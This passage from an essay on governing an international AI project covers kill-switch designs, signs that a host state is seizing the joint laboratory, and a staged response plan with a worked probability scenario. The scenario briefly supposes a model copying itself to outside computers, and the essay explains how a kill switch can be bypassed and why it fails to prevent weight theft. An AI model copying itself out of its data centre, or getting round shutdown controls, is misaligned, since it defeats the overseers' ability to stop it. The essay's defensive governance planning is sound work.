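If a single partner can stop the machines, it can use that power to demand concessions. A €10 billion data centre that lasts four years loses about €7 million of its value on every idle day, so a partner that stopped it in the fifth month of a 6-month run could demand a lot. But if the machines stop only when almost every partner withholds, the host can keep them running by winning over a few governments. With N = 4, a host that won over two partners would cut the chance of a stop from 80 to 26 per cent, because all six of the others would then have to withhold to stop the machines.

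The percentages don't account for alliances. Four of the founders in Forethought's plan (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with the United States. If any three of them kept sending, an American host could keep the machines running at N = 4. At N = 6, the host could not keep them running even with all four allies, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop the machines together. These last four could also do so over a trade dispute, but that risk is probably worth taking for a project with an American host.

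The partners also have to decide whether officials or computers send the messages. If a computer sends them automatically, a government has to decide to stop the machines, and the host can lobby against that decision. If an official has to approve each message, a government can stop the machines by doing nothing, which is easier politically but makes accidental stops more likely. With N = 6, the machines would keep running through three missed messages.

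A remote switch may conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the data centres used for training should have no connection to outside networks, which she says rules out remote shutdown. Partners could instead send officers to deliver by hand the messages that keep the machines running. A host that had seized the site would gain nothing by turning the officers away, because the machines would stop without the messages. But with weekly deliveries, the machines could run for up to a week after the partners decided to stop them, and copying a large model takes only hours. A kill switch therefore cannot prevent the theft of a model, and a host with enough chips of its own could run the stolen copy elsewhere.

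The host could also try to replace or bypass the switch. It would have the machines, its own engineers and as much time as it wanted, and some of the companies that made the equipment might be subject to its laws. Partners should assume that a capable host would eventually succeed. The switch is still useful if that takes weeks, because the partners could use the time to respond, and because tampering would be strong evidence of the host's intentions. It also helps deter seizure, because it lowers the chance that the seized assets will work. But the partners would have to install the switch before they delivered the chips, because a host that already had working machines would have little reason to accept one.

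### Recognising a seizure

A host that plans to run the site alone has to prepare, and its partners can see some of the preparations. It might stockpile spare parts, train its own engineers on equipment that foreign contractors usually maintain, or bring its currency reserves home before anyone can freeze them. Its ministers might start calling the laboratory a national asset. Officials might ask for staff lists sorted by nationality, or delay residence permits for the most senior foreigners.

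Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A request for staff lists costs nothing and may come from a tax office, but few governments would move large reserves without a good reason, so expensive preparations deserve the most attention. The partners should also watch the project's results, because a sudden advance can increase the host's temptation to seize the project even if the host's behaviour hasn't changed.

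The host must not have a vote on whether a seizure has taken place. Forethought's draft treaty lists enforcement among the major decisions, so the United States could block any action against itself. The other eight founders would need a separate agreement that lets five of them declare a seizure within six hours. Some acts should automatically count as a seizure, such as copying the weights, replacing the director by force or excluding the observers for more than a few hours.

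ITER's dispute procedure would be too slow. After a request for mediation, its members have 30 days to hold a meeting and 60 more to finish. But its rule on who mediates is worth copying. If the council's chair comes from a member involved in the dispute, someone from an uninvolved member mediates instead.

All the partner governments should hear of an emergency at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The partner governments would also need regular drills, because a plan that ministers first read during a crisis will probably fail.

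### The first day, month and year

| Period | What the partners do |
|---|---|
| First day | Withhold kill-switch messages, disconnect the other sites from the seized one, change passwords and encryption keys, tell staff to stop work, and announce what the host must do to end these measures |
| First month | Stop deliveries of chips, spare parts and software updates, withdraw maintenance crews, bring staff home, take control of the project's assets on their own soil, and start work again at the other sites |
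| First year | Set up a new headquarters, close their markets to products of the seized site, bring legal claims, and decide on what terms the host could return |

The partners can reverse the first day's measures within hours, which matters because they may have made a mistake. If the host withdraws its officials and lets the observers check the machines, the partners should switch everything back on.

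ITER's headquarters agreement gives staff the same help returning home during an international crisis as diplomats receive, and an AI project should copy that clause. The clause would not help the host's own citizens, whom the host may order to keep working, as Egypt ordered the Suez Canal Company's employees to do. At the hypothetical laboratory with 500 researchers, 150 could still be working there after the other 350 had left.

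Cutting off supplies would take a long time to hurt the host. If 8 per cent of the chips failed each year and the host could replace none, it would still have 92 per cent after a year and 78 per cent after three. Withdrawing maintenance crews would probably have an effect sooner, especially on cooling and networks, unless the host had already trained replacements.

Bostrom regards a partner's takeover of project assets on its own soil as a last resort. A takeover also creates a legal problem, because the data centres belong to the project and the host may have installed a director who claims to speak for it. A French or Japanese court might then have to decide which director represents the project. The founding treaty should therefore pass control to the remaining partners as soon as they declare a seizure, so that they can continue the project with the chips outside the host country.

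Partners might also consider harsher measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans against countries that try to build superintelligence, and disruption of the work if needed. The United States and China, which would lead the proposed coalition, could probably carry out those threats. Eight partners facing an American host could impose the export controls and some of the sanctions. A threat to disrupt American data centres would be hard to believe and dangerous to carry out, so they should leave it out of the plan.

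### An emergency that might be a seizure

At 10 p.m. on a Friday, a bank in the host country reports that someone has broken into its systems and traces the attack to the joint laboratory. The AI safety regulator asks the laboratory's duty officer to halt its newest model. The duty officer sees nothing wrong and wants to speak to the director first. At 10.30 the regulator orders an emergency entry. Six officials go in with two observers, one Japanese and one Canadian, and the officials have switched the machines off by midnight. All this is lawful, even if the bank turns out to be mistaken.

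A team from the host state's interior ministry might arrive at 2 a.m. with storage equipment. Its leader might say the model may have copied itself to computers elsewhere, and that investigators need the weights to recognise the copies. He might also send the observers outside, saying there may be a leak in the cooling system. His reasons could be true, but a host that wanted to steal the model could give the same ones.

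The partners can roughly estimate the chance that the host is planning a seizure. Suppose they put it at 20 per cent before the team arrived. They think a host planning a seizure would exclude the observers 80 per cent of the time, and a host facing a real emergency would do so 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such nights, 20 would be seizures, and the host would exclude the observers in 16 of them. The other 80 would be real emergencies, and the host would exclude the observers in 8 of them. Once the host has excluded the observers, the chance of a seizure is therefore 16 in 24, or two in three.

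Given those odds, the partners should take the first day's measures at once. Withholding the kill-switch messages does a sincere host no harm, because it wants the machines off anyway. Taking over the project's foreign assets would be premature, because doing so could end the partnership and there is still a one in three chance that the host is telling the truth.

The partners can offer the host everything it would need to deal with a real emergency. They propose to hand over digital fingerprints of the weights, which identify exact copies but cannot be run as a model. Engineers from both sides would search together for altered copies on an isolated machine, and the observers would go back in with protective equipment. The partners ask for an answer by 6 a.m., well before their plan's six-hour limit on excluding observers expires.

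Suppose a host that wants the model would refuse this offer 90 per cent of the time, and a sincere host would refuse it 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because its officials are tired or suspicious. If the host refuses, the chance that this is a seizure rises to 90 per cent, and the partners should vote to declare one. If the host accepts, the chance falls back to 20 per cent, and the partners can reconnect their other sites once the observers have confirmed that nobody copied the weights.

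These percentages are guesses, and a careful host could accept the offer after secretly making a copy. Both stories could also be true. The regulator may have stopped a dangerous model in good faith, and the interior ministry may then have seen its chance to take it. So even partners who are sure the host has seized the laboratory should not restart the same model elsewhere until the panel has examined it. They can continue with an older model until then.
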